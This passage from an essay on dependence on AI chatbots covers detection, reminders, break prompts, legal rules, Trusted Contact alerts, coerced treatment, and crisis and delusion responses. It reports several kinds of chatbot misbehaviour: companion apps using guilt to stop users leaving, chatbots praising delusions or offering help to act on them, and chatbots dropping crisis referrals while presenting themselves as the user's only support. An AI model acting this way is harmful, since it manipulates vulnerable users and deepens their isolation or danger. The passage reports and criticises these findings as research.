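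Under CRAFT, the clerk's sister offers dinner and company when he is away from the chatbot, so her warmth rewards time spent without it. The assistant can be warm only while he is using it, so its warmth rewards use. Its open questions also encourage him to send another message. A counsellor stops asking questions when the hour is up and the next client is waiting, but a chatbot conversation has no scheduled end.

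There is little evidence on whether warmth prolongs use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people given the more engaging voice talked for longer than people who typed, but they didn't end up more dependent. That is somewhat reassuring, though most participants were light users. Nobody has run the same comparison among people who already spend their evenings with a companion chatbot, and I think the sceptic may well be right that warmth prolongs their use.

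A colder assistant would not necessarily do better. The man can switch to a companion app in a minute, and a harsh reply gives him a reason to. If he is going to talk to a chatbot tonight anyway, one that asks about his sister is better for him than one that criticizes her. This is the usual argument for harm reduction, and its strength depends on how much the assistant does to point him towards other people.

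The company's interests make those efforts harder to trust. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but also that they don't want it to hold people's attention the way much media does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an intention to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". These commitments are useful because outsiders can hold the companies to them. But the company decides which time counts as beneficial, and it can easily count a lonely user's hours as beneficial when he says he loves the conversations. With a flat-fee subscription, though, a user who talks all night costs more to serve than one who talks for ten minutes, so the company may care less about his hours than about whether he renews.

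Some companion apps go much further than warmth by pressuring users not to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. The apps answered more than a third of the farewells analysed with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they had something more to tell them. In experiments, replies like these kept people in the conversation longer, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

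The anger is a form of reactance, but it can have a different effect here than in a family. A wife whose husband tells her she can't go may leave the room in response, whereas a user who types "you can't tell me when to leave" has sent another message, which the app will record as engagement. A company that judged its product by the number of messages sent would therefore conclude that guilt worked.

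This research on companion apps shows that some companies have shipped products that plead with users, and that looking only at time spent would hide the problem. It doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude pleads with users.

### Telling harm reduction from retention

An assistant's reply to a farewell is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can say good night to a chatbot and see what it writes back. An assistant that is trying to reduce harm says something like "Sleep well" and doesn't prolong the conversation with "Before you go, can I ask you something?" It also doesn't delay users who want to delete their account or download old conversations to keep. Cancelling should take no longer than signing up did.

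Changes outside the chat are harder to measure and matter more. If the assistant is helping, the man should see more of other people over the following months, or at least stop withdrawing from them. He should find it easier to get through an evening when the service is down. He may also tell someone about the chatbot, so that it is no longer a secret. His hours with it may fall, but they don't have to. If he still chats every night but has started having Sunday lunch with his sister again, harm reduction has achieved much of its purpose.

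Fewer hours of use would be weak evidence on their own that the assistant had helped a user. The user might have moved to another app, or the assistant might have become so preachy that the user now talks to nobody. To find out, a company would have to ask consenting users about their lives and compare people who got different styles of reply.

Suppose a company tested two versions of its assistant, assigning each at random to 10,000 willing adults who use it heavily. In this invented example, after three months, people with the first version spend 60 minutes a day with it and five hours a week with friends and family, and 80% renew their subscriptions. People with the second spend 45 minutes a day with it and six and a half hours a week with friends and family, and 74% renew. The second version is better for users on the measure that matters most, time with friends and family, but the company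 keeps 600 fewer subscribers out of every 10,000. A company that published a result like this and then released the second version would have given better evidence of its motives than any score for how kind the assistant's replies sound.

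## Reminders, detection and alerts on chatbot platforms

A platform can respond to heavy reliance without changing what its assistant writes. It can show a banner saying that the chatbot isn't human, suggest a break, or message someone the user knows. The company needs a signal for when to act, and the action has to affect the user as intended, but either step can fail. A prompt that appears after three hours of continuous chat never reaches a woman who opens the app forty times a day for three minutes each time, although she spends two hours a day on it. A prompt that does reach the right person may only irritate them.

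Most of the evidence on these measures comes from chatbot users themselves, though few of them were in serious trouble.

### Which signals track over-reliance

Session length is the easiest signal to collect, but it may be a poor signal of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States, 74 of whom agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots. The typical dependent user turned to a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the typical user in the rest of the sample. The dependent users' habit had also grown more over time, but the length of a single session did not clearly separate the two groups.

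The study counted only large differences, so it could have left out a modest one in session length. Participants also reported their own habits and dependence, and someone who notices that they consult a chatbot all day may call themselves dependent for that reason. For most of these young people, dependence meant handing over schoolwork, decisions and sometimes emotional problems. Only five of the 74 used a chatbot for company. The results therefore apply better to a student who can't start an essay alone than to the clerk with his companion.

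Existing questionnaires would not have solved the problem, because people who called themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements researchers use to measure dependence on AI.

Short sessions can also affect where people prefer to seek emotional support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) describes a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. A rule based on hours of use would not have detected this change. These are stated preferences, however, and participants may still have turned to their friends as often as before.

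People's reasons for using a chatbot may give an earlier warning. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI, then measured problematic use a year later. People who scored higher on any of the four motives studied (escape, company, entertainment and practical help) tended to report more problems at follow-up. The study could not establish that one motive mattered more than another.

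What people used AI for at the end of the year accounted for more of this link than how often they used it. For people seeking company, using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties accounted for 77% of the link, and frequency of use for 22%. The same pattern held for people who had wanted practical help. A man who signs up for help with spreadsheets and later starts discussing his divorce may therefore be more at risk than his original motive suggests.

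However, Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. The two measures also overlap, because the questionnaire they adapted to measure problematic use covers turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself a way of managing feelings. Some of that 77% may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint for problematic use, and the people who dropped out were more likely to have a mental health condition, so the study provides little evidence about severe cases.

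The best signal also depends on what a company wants to predict. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Character.AI users who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later, but using it for companionship did not predict who stayed. A detector trained to predict which customers will stay could easily miss users who are lonely.

### Looking for signs in the conversation

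A platform can also examine what people write. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional over-reliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified, or claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs. They listed harms separately, such as distress caused by the relationship with the chatbot. Human coders applied both lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated.

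At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but visible harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion. One user, for example, asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy", which may just have been for fun. Five histories contained about 61% of the messages showing any of these behaviours. A single sign is therefore weak evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for signs that recur and appear together.

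The researchers also tested whether AI models could detect these behaviours automatically. Models met the researchers' own standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They never detected the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning to the chatbot compulsively. These are among the behaviours that families would most readily recognise as over-reliance. They were also the rarest, with five examples and one, so the models had very few chances to detect them. Compulsive return may not show up in the text of a conversation, but a record of when someone opens the app might reveal it.

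Some harms depended on facts outside the chat. One woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, advice that fits most safety guidelines and would have passed an automated check. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of emotional reliance. At a rate this low, detection errors can distort the estimate, and they cause more trouble when a company acts on each flag. Among a million users, 1,500 would be affected and 998,500 would not. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both groups would flag 1,425 of the affected people and 49,925 of the others, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would be affected.

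The company could run another test on everyone flagged. The table assumes that each test is 95% accurate and that the tests' errors are independent.

| Stage | Affected people still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Two tests | 1,354 | 2,496 | 35% |
| Three tests | 1,286 | 125 | 91% |

Real tests would do worse than this because they tend to misclassify the same people. For example, all three could misclassify a woman who is writing a romantic novel with a chatbot. Before they began, Nguyen and colleagues removed by hand 41 histories that contained only role-played stories. A platform with millions of users would have to automate that step, and would sometimes get it wrong.

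The researchers' own detectors have the same difficulty with rare behaviour. The researchers tested each one on a set in which one message in five showed the behaviour. In the real conversations, only about one message in 70 showed a user seeking comfort from the AI in a way that counted as emotional dependence. A detector that caught 80% of such messages, and was right in 77% of its flags on the test set, would roughly match the best score for this behaviour. At the real rate, only about 16% of its flags would be right. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test.

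The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. Asking 49,925 unaffected people "What do you think you should do?" before giving advice takes each of them a few seconds, but locking their accounts or contacting their families does real damage. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should need stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. They suggest asking for a user's own judgement when the user keeps deferring to the AI, or encouraging other sources of support when the user starts to treat the AI as the only one. Nobody has yet tested whether these responses help.

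A detector that flags hardly anyone will leave most of the 1,500 affected people without help. That is a good argument for offering everyone mild help that requires no detection, such as an easy way to set their own limits.

### Telling users that a chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to have platforms regularly remind users that they are talking to a machine, which requires no detector. They hope this will make users less attached to the chatbot. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised this idea in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises.

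People in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Reminding them that a chatbot isn't human therefore corrects a mistake few of them are making. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

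Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might also hurt them. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Telling isolated users that their only confidant isn't human may make them feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could prompt suicidal thoughts if it makes someone want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their final message.

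Their argument is plausible but not proven, and they present it as a reason for more research. Parts of it are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder shouldn't give them a new reason to confide in it. It could do so only by bringing that fact to mind at a particular moment, which is possible but would need its own evidence. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo accepts that well-designed reminders might be useful and says researchers need to find the right wording and timing.

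One of the donated conversations suggests why the timing of reminders could matter. A man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked his name. He angrily told it to "pretend" to be human "for once". Replika hadn't formally reminded him that it was a chatbot, but its reply had much the same effect when he wanted somebody to listen.

Two large experiments found that a simple label had almost no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take their side. Some saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." They trusted the chatbot about as much as people who saw no banner, felt about as understood, and were about as willing to apologise.

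A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. It slightly reduced their trust and their desire to return, but it didn't make them more willing to repair the quarrel. A user could learn to distrust flattery in general and still believe the chatbot when it says their sister is unreasonable.

The other experiment suggests what a more useful notice might contain. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a political policy.

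| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI, with or without a label, so the label added no new information. Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions did give people new information, and it cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. People who saw the aim and instructions also rated the chatbot as slightly colder, but they weren't noticeably angrier.

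A companion app could try something similar. If the company has instructed its chatbot to ask a question whenever a user says goodnight, the app could tell users about that instruction. They might then find it easier to leave, but this is a guess, since a political campaign is very different from a companion someone has talked to for a year.

Neither experiment settles whether reminders hurt lonely people. Both used single short conversations with people recruited online, and neither measured dependence or specifically selected isolated people. The results give good reason to doubt that a basic label does much for ordinary users, but the possible harm to a small, vulnerable group remains untested, and an average across 2,610 people could easily hide it.

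### Prompts to take a break

A break prompt is meant to interrupt the session long enough that the user might decide to stop, not to change what they believe about the chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, but it has not published evidence on what users do next.

Gambling companies have used such prompts for years. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online casino that showed slot players a pop-up message after 1,000 games in a row. Only about 1% of the players stopped there, but even fewer had stopped at that point without the message, so it probably had some effect. An earlier prompt might work better, because a player who has just finished 1,000 games is especially hard to interrupt.

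Small studies of office work suggest that people object more to the timing of prompts than to the prompts themselves. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet that reminded 20 people to drink water and move about. Eight complained that it interrupted them while they were concentrating. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a difficult problem, then got up when a third arrived just after they had solved it. The pet looked sad when someone skipped a prompt, which one person experienced as a penalty. A companion chatbot that looked hurt when its user ignored a break prompt would be worse, because the user might stay to comfort it.

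In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), nine of 16 people ranked a plain break reminder last of four break methods. Some found it easy to ignore, and its countdown made some anxious about time. The methods participants preferred gave them something to do during the break. A chatbot prompt could do the same by reminding users of their plans for the evening instead of showing a clock.

These studies are about slot machines and desk work, so they can only suggest how to design a prompt for chatbot users. How users react may also depend on what they were getting from the conversation. Someone who has lost track of time may welcome a prompt, but someone calming down after a panic attack could feel dismissed. The platform could wait until the subject changes or the user starts to say goodbye. That would give it an excuse to delay the prompt indefinitely, so it would also need a deadline.

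### What the law requires

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and China's national rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. China's internet regulator published a draft of those rules in December 2025, and details marked "draft" below come from it.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
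| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and at least every three hours | For anyone who might mistake it for a person, and every three hours for known minors | A clear notice, repeated if the user seems over-reliant (draft) |
| Break prompt | None | Every three hours for known minors | After two hours of continuous use (draft) |
| Dependence | No duty to detect it | No duty to detect it | Companies must assess it and step in (draft); the final rules ban services that lead to it |

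New York's reminder must also say that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley. A lonely person could take that to mean nobody on the other end cares. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The European Union has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI since August 2026, but its rule is meant to ensure honesty rather than reduce dependence.

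The three-hour rules depend on session length, which did not distinguish dependent users from other users in the survey of young adults. Milton and colleagues point out this mismatch but don't think their findings are enough to justify changing the law immediately.

The clerk's case shows how arbitrary the timing of reminders can be. If he starts at nine, New York's three-hour reminder appears at midnight, which happens to be when he has agreed to stop. On nights when his sister cooks, he chats from eleven to one and gets no reminder. A midnight prompt that he set himself would work on both kinds of night, and it would remind him of his own decision to stop, rather than of the fact that his companion is an AI.

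California's rule depends on the company knowing that a user is a minor. A fifteen-year-old who has claimed to be twenty gets no break prompts, and has some reason to keep lying if they find such prompts annoying.

China's draft tells companies to look for dependence directly, which avoids the problem with session length but brings back the problem of false alarms. At the rates in the earlier example, a company with ten million users would wrongly flag about 500,000 of them. Under the draft, these users might get another reminder that the chatbot isn't human, which would do most of them little harm. Restricting their accounts would do them much more harm. A ban on services that lead to dependence also gives a company a reason not to look closely for it, because each case it finds could count as evidence against it.

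### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

The most intrusive step a platform can take is to alert someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult for the company to notify in an emergency. The contact has a week to accept the invitation, and either person can end the arrangement at any time.

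An alert begins when automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

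The human reviewers stop many of the false alarms that an automatic system would send. Telling the user before an alert is sent gives them a chance to speak first. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may still misrepresent what someone is going through.

Trusted Contact does not cover over-reliance. If the clerk named his sister as his contact, OpenAI would alert her only if he seemed to be in serious danger of harming himself. It would not tell her about his four hours a night, his late starts or the football he has given up, so the lack of an alert would not mean that his chatbot use is under control.

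Parental alerts came earlier and work in a similar way, but the user has less power. A parent links their account to a teenager's and can receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. An adult chooses their own contact and could pick a friend who has never criticised them. A teenager usually doesn't get that choice, and the parent may also control the phone. China's draft rules went further, requiring companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

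Letting users choose makes Trusted Contact easier to accept, but it also limits whom the feature can help. The man whose sister called his habit sick would probably not name her, and he may have nobody else to name. Users who have lost touch with family and friends might benefit most from somebody checking in, but they are the least likely to have a contact.

The case for extending the alerts to over-reliance is weak. Reviewers would have to sort through about 50,000 false flags for every million users, and over-reliance is much harder to judge than a threat of suicide. Relatives often already know how many hours the person spends on the chatbot, so the clerk's sister would learn little from an alert saying "your brother may be relying on ChatGPT too much." The alert would also show the clerk that his chatbot use is being reported to his family.

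### Whether watching moves the secrets elsewhere

People confide in chatbots partly because they expect no consequences at home or at work. Alerts weaken that expectation. A girl who believes ChatGPT might message her mother could tell a friend instead, which would often be better, but she could also move to an app without alerts or tell nobody.

No study has measured which of these happens. The disclosure rule from earlier suggests that it depends on who gets the message and what they might do. The alert adds to the chance of help if she expects her mother to sit with her and listen, but to the chance of punishment if she expects to lose her phone. An adult who has picked a kind friend to receive the alert has less to fear. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring can become surveillance, particularly if a company stores signs of reliance in a lasting profile or uses them to keep people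 engaged. Users who suspected that would have good reason to hold back, even if no relative was ever told.

Concealment would also mislead the company. After introducing alerts, it might see fewer messages about self-harm and conclude that its users were safer, when some had only become more careful about what they typed. A partner makes the same mistake when they see less chatbot use after a threat and believe that the threat worked.

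A company could test this by inviting a random half of willing adult users to set up Trusted Contact now and the rest three months later. Independent researchers could then ask both groups, anonymously, whether they had kept anything from the chatbot, used another one for private matters, or told a person how they were feeling. They would have to compare everyone invited, including those who didn't enrol, with everyone not yet invited, because people who choose to enrol probably already have better friends. A similar test with teenagers would need more care, and researchers should ask them what they think would happen at home if an alert arrived.

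## When firm pressure is warranted

The clerk's sister could wait a month for him to bring up his late starts. If he had told her that he was going to kill himself, he could have died while she waited for him to find his own reasons to get help. A month would also be too long to wait with a woman who has barely slept for four nights and is about to put her savings into a company she planned with her chatbot.

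There are arguments for pressure even when no disaster is close. Some people say later that they are glad somebody pushed them. It is also easy to mistake avoidance for patience. A father can tell himself that he is building trust while he avoids a conversation he dreads, and a year later he still hasn't asked his son anything. CRAFT gives relatives specific steps to take, but someone who has only read about it may keep up the pleasant dinners and never suggest treatment.

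Later gratitude is weaker evidence for firm pressure than it seems, because the people who express it are mostly those whom the pressure helped. It also can't show that a gentler approach would have failed. But it does mean that "leave me alone" isn't always a person's settled view.

### People who enter treatment under pressure

Many patients in addiction treatment are there because somebody made them go. *Coerced addiction treatment* (Urbanoski, 2010) reports that the criminal justice system referred 38% of people admitted to publicly funded programmes in the United States in 2006. If pressure ruined treatment, these patients should do clearly worse than volunteers.

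Urbanoski found that patients under legal pressure tended to stay in treatment longer and did about as well as other patients in the short term. Pressure from employers was linked to longer stays in some studies and to no difference in others. Patients pushed into treatment by their families were more likely to complete it than patients who referred themselves. Drinkers whose friends and family confronted them were later abstinent more often than drinkers nobody confronted, but less often than other people in treatment.

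Recent systematic reviews are more cautious. *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* (Campbell, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies, with 4,643 people, of court-ordered treatment as an alternative to prison. People under these orders did not differ clearly from comparison groups in drug use or depression. But the comparison of drug tests involved only ten people, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low certainty.

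A 2023 review for the Canadian Society of Addiction Medicine found 22 studies that compared pressured patients with volunteers. As CBC's *Forcing People into Drug Treatment is on the Political Agenda* reports, pressured patients did worse in ten, about the same in five and better in seven, mainly because they stayed in treatment longer. Only one of those seven found that they used less afterwards, and the improvement didn't last. Naeem, Rasheed and Ali (2026), in *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment*, hoped to compare compulsory with voluntary stays, but none of the 61 studies they included made that comparison.

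Volunteers and pressured patients also differ before treatment starts. *Cannabis treatment outcomes among legally coerced and non-coerced adults* reports that Texas adults whom the law had pushed into treatment were more likely to finish it and to be abstinent later, but that they also had less serious problems when they arrived. A single encounter with the police can put someone in treatment, whereas people who go on their own have often had problems for years.

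The most encouraging figures come from doctors and nurses who could lose their careers. *Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder* (Geuijen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies of programmes that regularly tested participants for drugs or alcohol. About 72% stayed abstinent and 77% were working at the end of the follow-up. But none of the studies had a proper control group, many participants joined only after successfully completing treatment, and doctors have unusually good reasons to stay sober.

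Locking people up for treatment has the worst record. Collins (2025), in *Narrative Review of the Literature on Involuntary Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, reports that systematic reviews found no lasting benefit. In Sweden, people released from compulsory care were 2.6 to 3.7 times as likely to die in the first two weeks as in later periods, often from an overdose. Collins works at a harm-reduction centre, and an Australian review, the Sax Institute's *Involuntary treatment for AOD*, is more favourable. It links compulsory treatment to lower drug use, based on evidence of low to medium quality. At least the overdose risk doesn't apply to chatbots, since it comes partly from losing tolerance for a drug while unable to get it.

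### Pressure to attend and confrontation once there

A person can be under pressure without feeling coerced. In one study that Urbanoski describes, a third of the patients sent to outpatient counselling by the law, and two thirds of those sent by their employers, said they felt no coercion. More than a third of those who had referred themselves said they felt some. An employee may regard "get help or lose your job" as a fair condition, while a man may book his own appointment because he is afraid of his wife.

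Pressure seems to help most when it adds to reasons the person already has. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* (DiClemente, Bellino and Neavins, 1999) describes a study in which outpatients with both strong reasons of their own and strong outside pressure attended best. Those with few reasons of their own did worst, however much pressure they were under. In another study, of 263 inpatients, people who had entered treatment because they might lose a job, a driving licence or a spouse did better than people under no such threat. People who had already suffered one of these losses did worse. Perhaps a threat works only while the person can still avoid the loss, though people who have already lost a job or a marriage may simply be more ill.

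When an employer insists on treatment, someone still has to help the patient find reasons that will last after the employer stops checking. *Mandatory substance use treatment for justice-involved persons in Germany* cites a review in which the more successful coerced programmes lasted over 90 days and enforced their requirements, but also used motivational techniques. The court or employer can be firm about attendance while the counsellor listens. The confrontational groups that White and Miller reviewed put the pressure inside the session instead.

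The clerk's manager could do the same. He might tell the clerk to be at his desk by nine or face a formal warning, and offer him time off to see someone about his sleep. He doesn't need an opinion about companion chatbots to say this. A counsellor, who wouldn't have to defend the warning, could then ask the clerk what he makes of it. Nobody has studied this with chatbot users, and I expect it would work less well if the manager called the clerk an addict in front of his colleagues.

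### When someone may be suicidal

If someone says they may kill themselves tonight, a friend should ask about it directly, stay with them and call emergency services, even if they object. They may be angry for months, but that is a smaller loss than their death, and the friend can try to repair the friendship afterwards.

An assistant can't be with a user in person, so its main options are to keep talking and to keep recommending help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each conversation opened with the simulated user expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a professional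 or another person, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted once the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01. Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

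| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked what stood in the way of getting help | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 0.1% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 1% | 83% |
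| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 1% | 34% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% |

The count of refusals makes some chatbots look more negligent than they were, because it ended at the first reply that didn't recommend help. A chatbot that paused to listen scored the same as one that had given up. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal, and after the subject changed, it recommended help again in three quarters of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only about 1%.

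Gemini 3.7 Flash has the opposite problem. It kept recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. A person who gets the same advice ten times without being asked what is happening to them may well stop reading it.

Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way. That question matters because the answer often helps determine what to do next. If a user can't face speaking aloud with a parent in the next room, the assistant can suggest a crisis line that takes text messages. If the user is afraid of being a burden, the assistant can help them write two sentences to a friend.

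The chatbots were only slightly more persistent when the danger was greater. They kept recommending help through an average of 3.0 refusals after a user expressed a passive wish to be dead, and 4.3 after a user stated an intention to act. Severity made more difference once the user had changed the subject. The chatbots then recommended help again in 40% of the mildest cases and 68% of the most serious.

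In the script's second refusal, the user says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to, as a person with severe emotional dependence might easily say. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the ones that most often presented themselves as the user's support. "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" may sound kind, but it is a poor answer to someone who has nobody else. In all five pairs of models that Nepal and colleagues could compare, the newer version persisted less than the older one, and in OpenAI's two pairs persistence fell by about half.

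Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The experiment used a simulated user who gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote, so it can't show which replies would have changed a real person's mind. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps. California's rule on crisis referrals doesn't settle the question either, since every chatbot tested made that first referral.

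On this evidence, an assistant should press the point without arguing. It can accept that the user doesn't want to call anyone right now, ask whether they are safe and what makes calling hard, and return to the subject a little later. It should return sooner and more often if the user has said they intend to act. If the user has set up an arrangement such as Trusted Contact, that can bring in another person.

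### Delusions and mania

A delusion is a belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it, so presenting more evidence is unlikely to shift it and can make things worse. A woman who thinks her colleagues are spying on her may decide that her brother is in on it if he takes their side. During mania, a person typically has enormous energy and confidence and needs little sleep. Someone in that state may feel better than ever and mistake a warning about money for envy.

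Agreeing with the user is no safer. *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist* (Craig, 2026) describes experiments at Columbia University in which psychiatrists wrote messages showing clear signs of delusion and sent them to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. About half the replies were appropriate, but the rest praised the beliefs or offered help in acting on them. In response to a message written as if from a woman who thought a clone had replaced her husband, ChatGPT offered to help her find clues and plan how to expose him. The psychiatrists don't think that chatbots alone cause psychosis, but they suspect that constant agreement can push someone who is already close to psychosis into it.

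Suppose a man tells his sister that he and his chatbot have found a formula that governments want to suppress. He has slept six hours in three days. The psychologist Xavier Amador, whose brother had schizophrenia, developed LEAP (listen, empathize, agree, partner), a method for relatives in this position.

She first *listens*, and repeats what he has told her without judging whether it's true: "You've found something, and you think people want to stop you publishing it." She *empathizes* with the feeling and says nothing about the formula: "That sounds frightening, and you must be exhausted." Then she looks for facts they *agree* on, such as how little he has slept and how badly he wants to think clearly. Finally they *partner* on a shared goal, such as seeing a doctor about his sleep that afternoon. If he asks whether she believes him, she can say that she sees it differently, that she could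 be wrong, and that she doesn't want to fall out over it.

LEAP is similar to motivational interviewing, but there is little evidence for LEAP itself. No large trial appears to have shown that it gets more people with delusions into treatment or keeps them safer. It is also slow, because building trust can take weeks. If the man is about to drive somewhere to confront the people he thinks are after him, his sister should call emergency services whether or not he agrees.

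An assistant would have to adapt LEAP, which advises relatives to hold back their opinion until the person asks for it. The man's chatbot may have spent two weeks praising his formula, so he could take its silence now as agreement. It should tell him once, plainly, that it can't confirm the discovery and that its earlier praise isn't evidence for it. Then it can ask how he is sleeping and who is with him.

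The best evidence that one such reply can matter comes from simulations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis and mania, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest, and rose fastest during a conversation, for simulated users with psychosis or mania.

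The researchers then looked for the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more. They continued the conversation twice from there, once with that reply and once with a calmer one in its place. After the calmer reply, the chatbot's next message was less concerning. Over the following five exchanges, its scores averaged about 0.4 points lower, and the gap did not clearly narrow.

That is a small improvement. A conversation that would have continued at a score of 7 continued at about 6.6, so one good reply didn't make it safe. The scoring model also read the whole conversation each time, so a calmer earlier reply may have made the later ones look better than they were. Clinicians' ratings agreed only moderately with the model's (r = 0.49), though clinicians agreed with one another slightly less. No real person took part, and the experiment didn't compare a reply in the style of LEAP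 with one that argued. Still, the results from Weilnhammer and colleagues give companies a good reason to step in at the first bad reply rather than later.

### Children

Parents don't need a thirteen-year-old's consent to take a phone out of the bedroom at night. They are responsible for her, and she may not be able to judge how a companion app is affecting her sleep or schoolwork. Studies of parents' restrictions give little reason to expect that rules alone will break a habit, but a rule can still get her to bed on a given night.

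How parents impose a limit still affects what the child tells them afterwards. The survey by Selçuk and colleagues suggests that using guilt is more of a problem here than setting plain rules. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's *Involuntary Treatment for Severe Substance Use Disorders* (2025) cites research in which most young people found compulsory psychiatric treatment more punishing than helpful. Some became reluctant to tell anyone about suicidal feelings, though others said it had brought them more support from their families. In a study from Alberta, parents who had forced a child into drug treatment were often glad of a few safe days, but also reported resentment and damaged trust.

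Taking away a teenager's phone at night is far milder than locking someone in a ward, so it should do less harm. UMass Chan Medical School's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* suggests limits on late-night use and a clear agreement that the chatbot is not for crises. It also suggests starting with an open question, such as what the teenager talks about with the chatbot. This advice comes from clinicians, and nobody has tested it in a trial.

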